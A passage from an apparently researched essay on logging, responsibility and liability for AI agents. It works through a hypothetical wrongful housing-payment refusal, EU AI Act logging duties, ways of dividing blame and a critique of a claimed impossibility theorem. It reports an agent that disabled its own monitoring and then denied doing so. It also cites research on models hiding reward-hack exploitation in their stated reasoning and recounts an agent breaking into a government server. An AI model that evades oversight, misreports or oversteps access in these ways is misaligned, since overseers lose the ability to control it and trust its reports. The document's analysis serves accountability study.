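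Such a chain can prove that nobody has altered an entry since the last code went to the auditor, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that every event has an entry. He and Yu assume that every change to the system passes through their checking software and that the snapshot is complete. If the officer can send a refusal by ordinary email, the refusal could be missing from an intact chain. He and Yu's entries also have no fields for what a reviewer saw or did, so an office would have to add them.

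The agent must not control the recorder either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened monitoring of its own work and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). At the housing office, the filter and the databases should therefore write their own entries, and the agent should not have permission to edit the log or change its settings.

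### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply to both the provider and the deployer. For an agent like the housing office's, they take effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Yes | No |
| Explain how to collect and interpret the logs | Yes | No |
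| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system in a workplace | No | Yes, if an employer |
| Tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | No | Yes, for uses listed in Annex III |

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes these purposes but no format or specific fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, for which logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. No similar requirement applies to rent payments,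 so a log could comply without naming the officer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share the work, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the Act. It says a log must also show when authority passed from one party to another, when somebody exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. The Act's wording doesn't state this, but the interpretation fits the purpose of monitoring well, because a provider can't learn that reviewers are releasing blocked cases if the log doesn't record what reviewers do. IAPP, a professional association for privacy, similarly criticises deployers who present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It says the evidence should include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority and the trigger for intervening.

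The logs must be kept for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. The same rule applies to providers, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A family that loses its home may take longer than six months to find a lawyer, so the office would be sensible to keep its records until the time for appeals and lawsuits has run out. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amending regulation on EUR-Lex lets the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The law of evidence governs how much weight a court gives such records.

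### Whether an agent's reasons are its real ones

He and Yu's chain accurately records the justification the agent wrote. That justification may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not report the factors that actually led to the agent's choice.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

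Other tests find far fewer problems. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Since the same Claude model did badly on the test with hints, a single faithfulness score for a model doesn't mean much. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

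*OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked 13 models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower case, and that they mostly failed. Models that can't control how they write their reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to disguise it, which is encouraging for anyone who monitors it. But undisguised reasoning may still leave out what influenced a model's answer.

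An investigator should treat the agent's reasons as a lead to check. If the agent wrote that it proposed refusal because income was too high, the investigator can run the case again in a test copy with a lower income figure, then with the original figure and a different surname. If the stated reason is accurate, the proposal should change in the first test but not in the second. Each version needs many runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The records should include the data the agent saw and the model version, since nobody can set up the test without them.

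Even accurate explanations can also misplace blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that gives reasons after the fact seems blameworthy, which draws attention away from its developers. They add that such explanations can make the people affected seem to have had control. Suppose the refusal letter had told the mother that she would have received the money if she had sent a recent payslip. That might accurately describe how the software worked, but it would suggest that the eviction was partly her fault, even though she had just lost her job and had no recent payslip to send.

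### Chains of agents

The record is harder to keep when the housing agent delegates work. It might ask one company's agent to find income data, and that agent might call another company's agent to read scanned documents. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, observes that no person chose this combination of agents and that the deployer may not know which ones took part. If nobody recorded what the agents sent each other, a court has no basis for deciding which one caused the harm.

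To remedy this, she would require a record at each handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. She notes that some of the technical groundwork exists, including OpenTelemetry's shared conventions for tracing agents' actions, but no law requires companies to use it. A record of most handoffs may not be enough. If each handoff independently has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, an investigator can follow an entire chain of ten handoffs only about 60% of the time.

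South and colleagues suggest that a receiving agent return a structured statement of what it understands its permissions to be, which the first agent or its user can log and approve. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it has read-only access to two columns of a 2025 dataset. The receiving agent would later return a receipt for the data it accessed. In the housing case, a receipt reading "annual tax record, previous year" would have exposed the problem before the agent proposed anything, if the filter or a person had read it. A receipt is reliable only if the agent that issues it is honest and accurate, so an investigator would also want the tax authority's own log.

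### Records of the reviewer

Most of the fields about the officer also serve as workplace surveillance. The office can use the same log that shows she had too little time to rank her against her colleagues by seconds per case. That would give her a reason to work faster, which is the opposite of what the families need. If the office instead rewards longer viewing times, she can leave files open without reading them, and the field will no longer show how long she spent reviewing each case.

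The Act gives her limited protection. According to the European Commission, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before making the workers "subject to" a high-risk system. An officer who reviews the agent's proposals may not count as subject to it, and even if she does, informing her doesn't restrict what her manager may do with the log.

The office could choose to use only anonymised viewing times to set a safe number of cases per day, and open an individual's times only when somebody disputes a decision. The officer should be able to see her own record, since it may be her best defence. The office should also log the decisions of the people above her, including who set the quota of forty cases and when. Otherwise, an investigator will have a second-by-second record of the officer's conduct and no record of the manager's, and will tend to find the officer at fault.

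### How the detail grows with autonomy

When a person directs each step, much of what happened can be reconstructed from her memory and her requests. As the agent takes over more steps, the record has to supply what a person directing them would have known.

| Officer's role | What she could tell an investigator | What the record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which records she asked for and why | The results she received |
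| Collaborator | The plan and the parts she did | Who did each of the other parts |
| Consultant | The plan and her answers to questions | Every step the agent took between questions |
| Approver | The proposals that reached her | The data behind each proposal, what her screen showed, and the proposals she never saw |
| Observer | Very little about any one case | The whole run, the instructions in force, and counts across cases |

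If every action is recorded, an agent that takes 1,200 actions a day produces about 220,000 entries in six months, more than anyone can read. The office could store one summary per decision, with the detailed steps underneath, and keep fuller records of actions that are hard to reverse. It should be careful about discarding records of harmless actions, because the pattern of repeated document requests, for example, shows up only if the office has kept enough of them to count.

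Someone also has to read the records. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to document the Medicare breach. At the housing office, someone reading a sample of refusals each month might have caught the mother's case just before the eviction.

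## Ways to divide responsibility among people and agents

A complete record of the refusal would show that the agent proposed it, the filter blocked it and the officer released it after 38 seconds, but not how much of the blame is hers. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to be responsible for an outcome like this, and computer scientists have devised formulas for dividing responsibility into shares.

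### The responsibility-gap argument

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody is responsible. With an addition from Sparrow, who wrote about autonomous weapons, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. When a machine learns as it works, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
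3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless (Sparrow's addition).
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But the manufacturer of this elevator can say that the system changed its own settings after installation. The housing agent raises the same problem even if it learns nothing after deployment, because nobody had specified that it would use last year's tax record.

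The premise about prediction is the weakest. A competent provider could have predicted that the agent would sometimes rely on old records, even if nobody could have predicted that it would use that record for that family. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions of this kind because they don't guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. This seems hasty, since people blame a driver with worn brakes for taking the risk even though he cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without warning of the dangers.

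If people can be responsible for taking a risk, the responsibility gap covers only harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Such harm is not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He claims that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

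### Replies, and four kinds of gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. For example, people can respond to a harmful agent by correcting it, but that would give a family evicted because of the agent's decision nobody to hold to account.

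In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues against the pessimists that, given a plausible limit on when gaps can arise, it is unclear which situations produce them. He also doubts that gaps would matter much if they did occur. He tries to answer the two main worries, which are that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would make autonomous weapons incompatible with the rules for fighting a war justly.

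Whether a responsibility gap matters depends on what is missing. The city can still compensate the family and fix the agent if nobody deserves blame for the refusal, but the family can't contest the refusal if nobody can explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* separates four problems that had been grouped under the term "responsibility gap". The examples in the table apply them to the housing office.

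| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent still used an old record |
| **Moral accountability** | Someone who can explain their own part to the people affected | The officer cannot tell the mother why she released the refusal |
| **Public accountability** | An official who can explain the decision to the public | The director cannot tell the council how the agent assesses income |
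| **Active responsibility** | People who know that they have a duty to prevent the harm, and can carry it out | Nobody has the job of checking that income records are current |

Matthias's argument concerns only the culpability gap, where Königs's optimism is also most convincing. The office could close the other three gaps with better records, training and clearly assigned duties, without finding anyone to blame.

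Contrary to Matthias, Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. This fits the housing case better, since the officer, her manager, the director and the provider could each have done something to prevent the eviction. The difficulty is then deciding how much responsibility each of them bears.

### The but-for test and degrees of responsibility

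The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent and the officer both caused the original refusal in this sense. The test fails when either of two actions would have been enough to produce the outcome on its own.

Suppose the office changes its procedure so that the filter and the officer check each proposed refusal separately, and the letter goes out at the end of the day if at least one of them has cleared the refusal. The agent wrongly proposes to refuse a family, and both clear it. If either had blocked the refusal, the letter would still have gone out because the other had cleared it. Under the but-for test, the agent's proposal is therefore a cause and neither clearance is, even though the family would have received the money if both checks had worked.

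The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the test with Halpern's own approach. Under Wright's test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The agent's proposal and the filter's clearance are together enough to send the letter, but neither is enough alone, so the filter's clearance counts as a cause. The officer's clearance also counts. However, the test determines only whether something is a cause, not how much responsibility it carries.

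Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the answer into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

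In the housing case, the agent's proposal was decisive as things stood, so its degree of responsibility is 1. The filter's clearance would have been decisive only if the officer had blocked the refusal. That takes one change, so the filter's degree is 1/2. The officer's is also 1/2, for the same reason.

These figures depend on details that have little to do with how carefully anyone worked. Suppose the letter goes out as soon as either check clears it. The filter takes a fraction of a second, so the refusal has already gone out when the officer clears it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle, but it isn't a cause, so its degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows that Billy could have missed. The officer's degree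 would fall from 1/2 to 0, although she made the same mistake.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another method in 1953, for dividing what a group of players achieves together. It adds the contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and credits whichever one completes the result. The refusal needs the agent's proposal and at least one clearance:

| Order | Who completes the refusal |
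|---|---|
| Agent, filter, officer | Filter |
| Agent, officer, filter | Officer |
| Filter, agent, officer | Agent |
| Filter, officer, agent | Agent |
| Officer, agent, filter | Agent |
| Officer, filter, agent | Agent |

The agent completes the refusal in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The filter and the officer get 1/6 each.

The Shapley shares add up to 1 because each is a portion of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 2 because each separately measures how close one party's action came to deciding the outcome, and several parties can score 1 at once. If the city pays the family $6,000 and wants to divide the cost, it needs shares like Shapley's, which give $4,000, $1,000 and $1,000. A degree of 1 is more useful if the city wants to know which party could have prevented the refusal on its own.

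The two measures respond differently to the number of checks. In each row, the agent proposes the refusal and every checker approves it.

| Clearances needed | Degree: agent | Degree: each checker | Shapley: agent | Shapley: each checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| One of three | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Both of two | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding a third careless checker makes the other two look less responsible on both measures, although they did nothing differently, so neither number should be used to judge how well a reviewer did her job. When the office needs both clearances, everyone has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as someone who made the whole decision alone. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this problem, comparing the only voter in a 1–0 election with one of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. They mention work on a definition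 that uses the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

A Shapley share is also an average over hypothetical situations, so it is less suitable for investigating a single incident. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compares such averages with a direct measure of responsibility for individual incidents in recommender systems, which choose the items shown to a user. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.85 to 0.97). When a control had caused the system to include an item, the control with the highest Shapley-type score was responsible at least 96% of the time. But the average also counts situations in which the actual outcome would not have occurred, so a high score can't prove that a control was responsible for a particular incident.

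### Shares when the outcome is uncertain

In the examples so far, each combination of actions always leads to the same result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases where the result depends partly on chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop. The second would have had a 60% chance.

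To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib fix the actual choices of some cars and assume that the others do their best to avoid a crash:

| Cars held to their actual choice | What the others do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First car | Second brakes | 0.6 |
| Second car | First brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

If the first car doesn't brake, the chance of a crash rises from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if the second car doesn't brake either. The average of those increases, 0.48 and 0.8, is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car gets the larger share of responsibility because it would have been more likely to stop if it had braked.

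The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to no one. This seems right and resembles Matthias's treatment of the technician who lost the Mars vehicle.

An advantage of the method for the housing office is that it considers what people were able to do. An officer who would have missed most errors even at her best would get a small share, and a manager who could easily have lowered the quota would get a larger one. But somebody would have to estimate those chances, perhaps by planting invented applications among the real ones. Mu and Najib don't claim that the shares measure moral responsibility, which they consider a much harder problem.

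### From a causal share to blame

In the example with two separate checks, the agent has the largest share of responsibility on both measures, but it cannot be held accountable for the refusal or pay compensation. Somebody has to decide whether its share passes to the provider that built it or to the office that gave it access to tax records, and the formulas don't help with that.

Shapley values divide responsibility only among the parties included in the model. In the original refusal, where the filter blocked the proposal and the officer released it, the officer's share is 1/2 if the model includes only the agent, the filter and the officer. If the model also includes the manager, and a lower quota would have led the officer to catch the mistake, her share falls to 1/3. An investigator who leaves the manager out can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still create a moral crumple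 zone, in which the officer takes blame that belongs to others.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition of responsibility, and define blame separately. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

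Suppose the housing officer, working under the new procedure, believes that 10% of proposed refusals are wrong and that the filter clears half of the wrong ones. If she clears a wrong refusal, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 when the filter also clears it and 1 when the filter blocks it, for an average of 0.75. Her degree of blame is 0.10 × 0.75, or 0.075. But if she should have noticed that the income figure was a year old, and this made the refusal 80% likely to be wrong, her degree of blame is 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60.

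Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what he knew, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula doesn't determine whether he should have known. For the officer, the answer depends largely on whether she had time to find out.

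The result also depends on whether the calculation uses what people knew before the harm or what they know afterwards. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, which puts the damage at $100.

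*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a "Downstream Principle", which makes each autonomous party responsible for what it chooses to accept and act on, rather than assigning each a fraction of the responsibility. A language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, the agent software for acting on the model's response, and the user for relying on the whole chain. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

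This rule is easy to apply, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever comes last. The housing officer accepted the agent's proposal, so she would answer for it even though she had little chance to check it. In the Medicare breach, the rule would make the portal responsible for granting the agent access. Services Australia could fairly be criticised for the weakness in its server, but it had not agreed to let anyone exploit that weakness. Burgess allows negligence to shift the balance of blame, which would help in both cases, but then the rule alone doesn't decide them.

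### A claimed limit on dividing responsibility

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, presented a theorem according to which no acceptable division of responsibility exists once agents become autonomous enough. They require a division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only parties whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given that party's action and information at the time.
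- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share reaches some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

They then describe each agent's autonomy with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Epistemic autonomy** is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's.
- **Executive autonomy** is how often the agent does something its supervisor would be unlikely to choose.
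- **Evaluative autonomy** is how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's.
- **Social autonomy** is roughly the share of its communications that the agent starts without being told to.

The theorem uses only the first two, which they define as follows:

epistemic autonomy = 1 − I(Bₐ; Bₕ) / H(Bₐ)

executive autonomy = 1 − P(the agent's action is one the supervisor would approve)

H(Bₐ) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures how uncertain someone with no information about those beliefs would be. I(Bₐ; Bₕ) is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. Multiplying the agent's epistemic autonomy by its executive autonomy gives its "compound autonomy". For example, an agent with an epistemic autonomy of 0.80 and an executive autonomy of 0.875 has a compound autonomy of 0.70.

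Compound autonomy differs from autonomy in the ordinary sense of acting without a person deciding each step. If the housing agent sent every refusal unsupervised but always chose what the officer would have chosen, its compound autonomy would be 0.

The theorem applies only if people and agents form a feedback loop. Suppose one agent collects income records, a second proposes decisions and an officer corrects them, and the first agent then changes which records it collects in response to her corrections. That is a loop of three. The argument has four steps:

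1. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so by attributability only those parties can have a share.
2. Each party's ability to foresee such an outcome is at most 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. By foreseeability, that is also the most responsibility any party can bear.
3. The n parties in the loop can therefore bear at most n × (1 − Λ) between them.
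4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if n × (1 − Λ) is less than 1. This happens when Λ > 1 − 1/n.

Here n is the size of the smallest loop that includes both a person and an agent. For a loop of three, the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.70, each party can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility and all three together at most 0.90, so no party bears the remaining 10%.

The theorem doesn't apply to one-way chains of review, however autonomous the agents are. The original housing procedure was such a chain, because the agent did not adapt to the officer's decisions. The theorem also doesn't cover the paper's opening case, in which a hospital's AI system reallocates ventilators against the doctors' rules and a patient dies. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's simplified model of that hospital, the lowest compound autonomy in the loop is only 0.175. The agent that allocates resources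 does not count, because it forms no loop with a doctor.

### Errors in the proof

The limit on foresight in step 2 cannot be right as stated. Suppose an application can end only in payment or refusal, and both depend only on the loop. With Λ at 0.70, the officer could not give either outcome a probability above 0.30, so her two probabilities would add up to at most 0.60. But they have to add up to 1, because one of the outcomes must happen.

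The mistake comes from treating a limit on information as a limit on probability. If the officer knows little about what the agents are doing, that knowledge can't improve her prediction much, but she may still be able to predict an outcome that is likely anyway. If the office refuses 90% of applications, she can expect a refusal with 90% confidence while knowing nothing about the agents. The first proof in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix accounts for this by limiting foresight to the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on information. The final result omits the ordinary probability without explanation.

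The shares of responsibility for a rare outcome may add up to less than 1, but the agent's autonomy need not be the reason. Suppose two clerks work in a loop with an agent that almost always does what they would approve, and all three assign a 5% probability to a wrongful refusal. Under the foreseeability axiom, the three together can bear at most 15% of the responsibility for such a refusal, which leaves at least 85% unassigned even though the agent has almost no autonomy.

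This example also undermines the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. To prove that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga give each party a share in proportion to its foresight. This satisfies the foreseeability axiom only if the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1, which they take from an "exhaustiveness condition" they attribute to Wright's test of causation. But Wright's test identifies causes and implies nothing about how well people foresee outcomes. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore assume the claim rather than derive it, and the same is true of the "sharp phase transition" they report at the threshold.

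Step 1 has a problem that matters more in practice. The proof that some outcomes depend only on the loop assumes that nothing done outside it can affect what happens inside. But a manager outside the loop can set the officer's quota, and a director can write the agents' instructions. Both can change the outcome, so both could bear some of the responsibility that is supposedly left over. The theorem can rule them out only if nobody outside can influence the loop, which is rare in an office.

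The threshold also rises as loops get longer, from 0.5 for two parties to 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The proof gives every party the same maximum share, so each extra party adds to the total that the group can bear. At a compound autonomy of 0.70, the housing office could eliminate its 10% shortfall by adding a fourth party, since 4 × 0.30 is 1.2. This is odd, because adding people normally makes it harder to find out who was responsible, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. The non-vacuity axiom somewhat limits how far adding parties can help, because no division is acceptable if the maximum share is below the required minimum.

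Tibebu and Shemtaga report that tests on 3,000 systems confirmed all their predictions, but the systems were synthetic, with random autonomy scores and random connections between five people and five agents. The shortfall was zero in every system below the threshold and positive in every system above it that contained a loop. This result follows from their formula for the shortfall, 1 − n × (1 − Λ), which becomes positive exactly at the threshold. They acknowledge that the tests show only that the model is consistent with itself, and that autonomy in real systems still needs to be measured.

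### Whether the axioms are reasonable

A correct proof would still depend on the axioms, and two of them are questionable. The foreseeability axiom compares a share of responsibility with a probability, which are different kinds of quantity. A driver who reads messages at the wheel may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone on a given trip. If he does, the axiom limits his share to 0.1%, although most people would hold him almost entirely responsible. It seems more sensible to ask whether he should have foreseen the danger and, if so, to judge his share on other grounds, such as how easily he could have avoided it.

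Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also falls when a person thinks harm is unlikely. That causes no contradiction, because their degrees of blame don't have to add up to 1. The impossibility comes from combining a limit on each share with a fixed total.

The case for completeness is strongest when people are dividing money, since the family's losses are a fixed sum that somebody has to bear. But blame has no fixed total, so if two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame, and finding a third who helped does not make the first two less guilty. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole harm. But this rule suggests that the law can treat each wrongdoer as fully responsible, in which case their shares add up to more than 1. In Mu and Najib's example,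 the shares reasonably add up to less than 1.

### Weaker axioms and shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate some of these objections. They calculate that the threshold rises to 1 − γ/n if a division has to assign only a fraction γ of the responsibility. For a loop of three, it is 0.70 if 90% has to be assigned and 0.83 if half does. They conclude that weakening completeness postpones the impossibility without removing it, and they regard any unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. Their reply still relies on the faulty limit on foresight, and they don't explain why leaving unavoidable risk unassigned would be a failure.

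They also consider limiting the whole group's responsibility by what its members could foresee together, and say that the impossibility would then begin at a higher level of autonomy. They give no figure for that level, and their argument in the appendix is one sentence long. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They associate that view with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but Western institutions hold groups responsible too, as OpenAI's apology for the Medicare breach illustrates.

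The paper's most alarming claim is that no amount of transparency, auditing or oversight can solve the problem "at a fixed autonomy level". This claim depends heavily on how the paper defines autonomy. If the housing agent's reports helped the officer understand its estimate of each family's income, its epistemic autonomy would fall, even if it took just as many actions without approval. Tibebu and Shemtaga would count this as reducing autonomy rather than improving oversight. An office that wants to know whether better reports would help can ignore the distinction.

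For highly autonomous systems, they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals, perhaps using a version of the Shapley value, but they leave the details to a later paper. A forum can already apply a simple form of this idea by treating the housing office as a single actor, as Bovens describes. The office could then argue with the provider about how to divide the cost.

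## How the law assigns liability for an agent's acts

To get compensation for the eviction, the family has to sue somebody on grounds a court recognises. Its lawyer would probably consider negligence, product liability, an employer's liability for its staff, and agency law, all of which are older than AI. The details vary between countries, so the table gives the usual requirements in common-law systems such as the United States.

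| Route | Likely defendant | What the family must prove | Where the agent's autonomy gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Housing office or provider | The defendant owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates | Showing that a careful organisation would have foreseen the agent's choice |
| Product liability | Provider | The agent was defective and the defect caused the harm | Showing a defect in software that behaves differently from one run to the next |
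| Employer's liability | Housing office | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of her work | The agent is not an employee, so its mistakes don't count |
| Agency law | Housing office or provider | One party acted for another and within its authority | Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense |

### Negligence

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality:

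B < P × L

A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a second reviewing officer would cost $60,000 a year and prevent fifteen wrongful evictions, each of which costs a family $6,000. The office would be negligent to leave one officer with forty cases a day, because the second officer would prevent $90,000 in losses. An automatic check on the date of each income record might cost $2,000 and prevent many of the same evictions, so leaving it out would be even harder to defend. Courts seldom have such precise figures and often look at what other careful organisations do.

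A claimant generally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. An office that lets software refuse emergency payments can foresee wrongful refusals, even if nobody could have foreseen that the agent would use last year's tax record. The defense that a harm was unforeseeable is stronger when the agent does something more unusual. Before the Medicare breach, a company that asked an agent to research medical spending could have said, fairly plausibly, that it had not expected the agent to break into a government server. That defense will be harder for the next company to make.

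If the family also sues the provider, the provider will point out that an officer released the refusal after the filter blocked it. Someone else's later mistake usually relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and there is plenty of evidence that overloaded reviewers approve things they shouldn't.

The family also has to prove what went wrong in a system it can't inspect. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, argues that courts don't always need to examine the system itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court might also infer fault from a refusal that broke the office's written rule.

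The largest obstacles for this family have little to do with AI. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and the family's first loss was a payment. The office is also a public body. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) notes that the law shields many governments from liability by default, and doubts that lawsuits would influence officials much anyway, because officials respond more to political than economic incentives.

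In California, immunity can make it harder to hold a city liable when an agent acts without an officer. A city there is generally liable for damages only where a statute makes it so. One such statute covers wrongs that employees commit at work, including the officer's carelessness but not the agent's errors. If the agent sent refusals without any officer, the family would have to show that an employee was careless at an earlier stage, perhaps in configuring the agent, and the immunity for policy decisions might protect that employee. Another statute covers breaches of a mandatory duty that the law imposes to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The family could use it if the council had adopted the rule about current income as binding law rather than office guidance.

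### Employers, agents and two court cases

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. To hold the office liable on this basis, the family would have to prove that the officer was negligent when she released the refusal. If most competent officers with forty cases to clear would have done the same, she was probably not negligent, and the family would have to argue instead that the office itself was careless in setting the quota.

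As an office hands decisions to an agent, fewer of the office's mistakes are wrongs by an employee, so employer's liability covers fewer of them. Courts could fill this gap by asking whether a human clerk who did what the agent did would have been negligent. Srinivasan sees a further problem when one company's agent calls on another's, because employer's liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. This seems to overstate the requirement. A delivery company can be liable for a driver's speeding even if it forbade speeding, as long as he was doing his job at the time. The difficulty with a chain of agents is more that none of them has an employer.

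Agency law determines when the acts of one party, the agent, bind another, the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent in this sense. The refusal letter is therefore the housing office's letter, even if no officer read it.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight, so it refused him the discount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt should have followed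 its link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024 and awarded him C$812.02, including fees.

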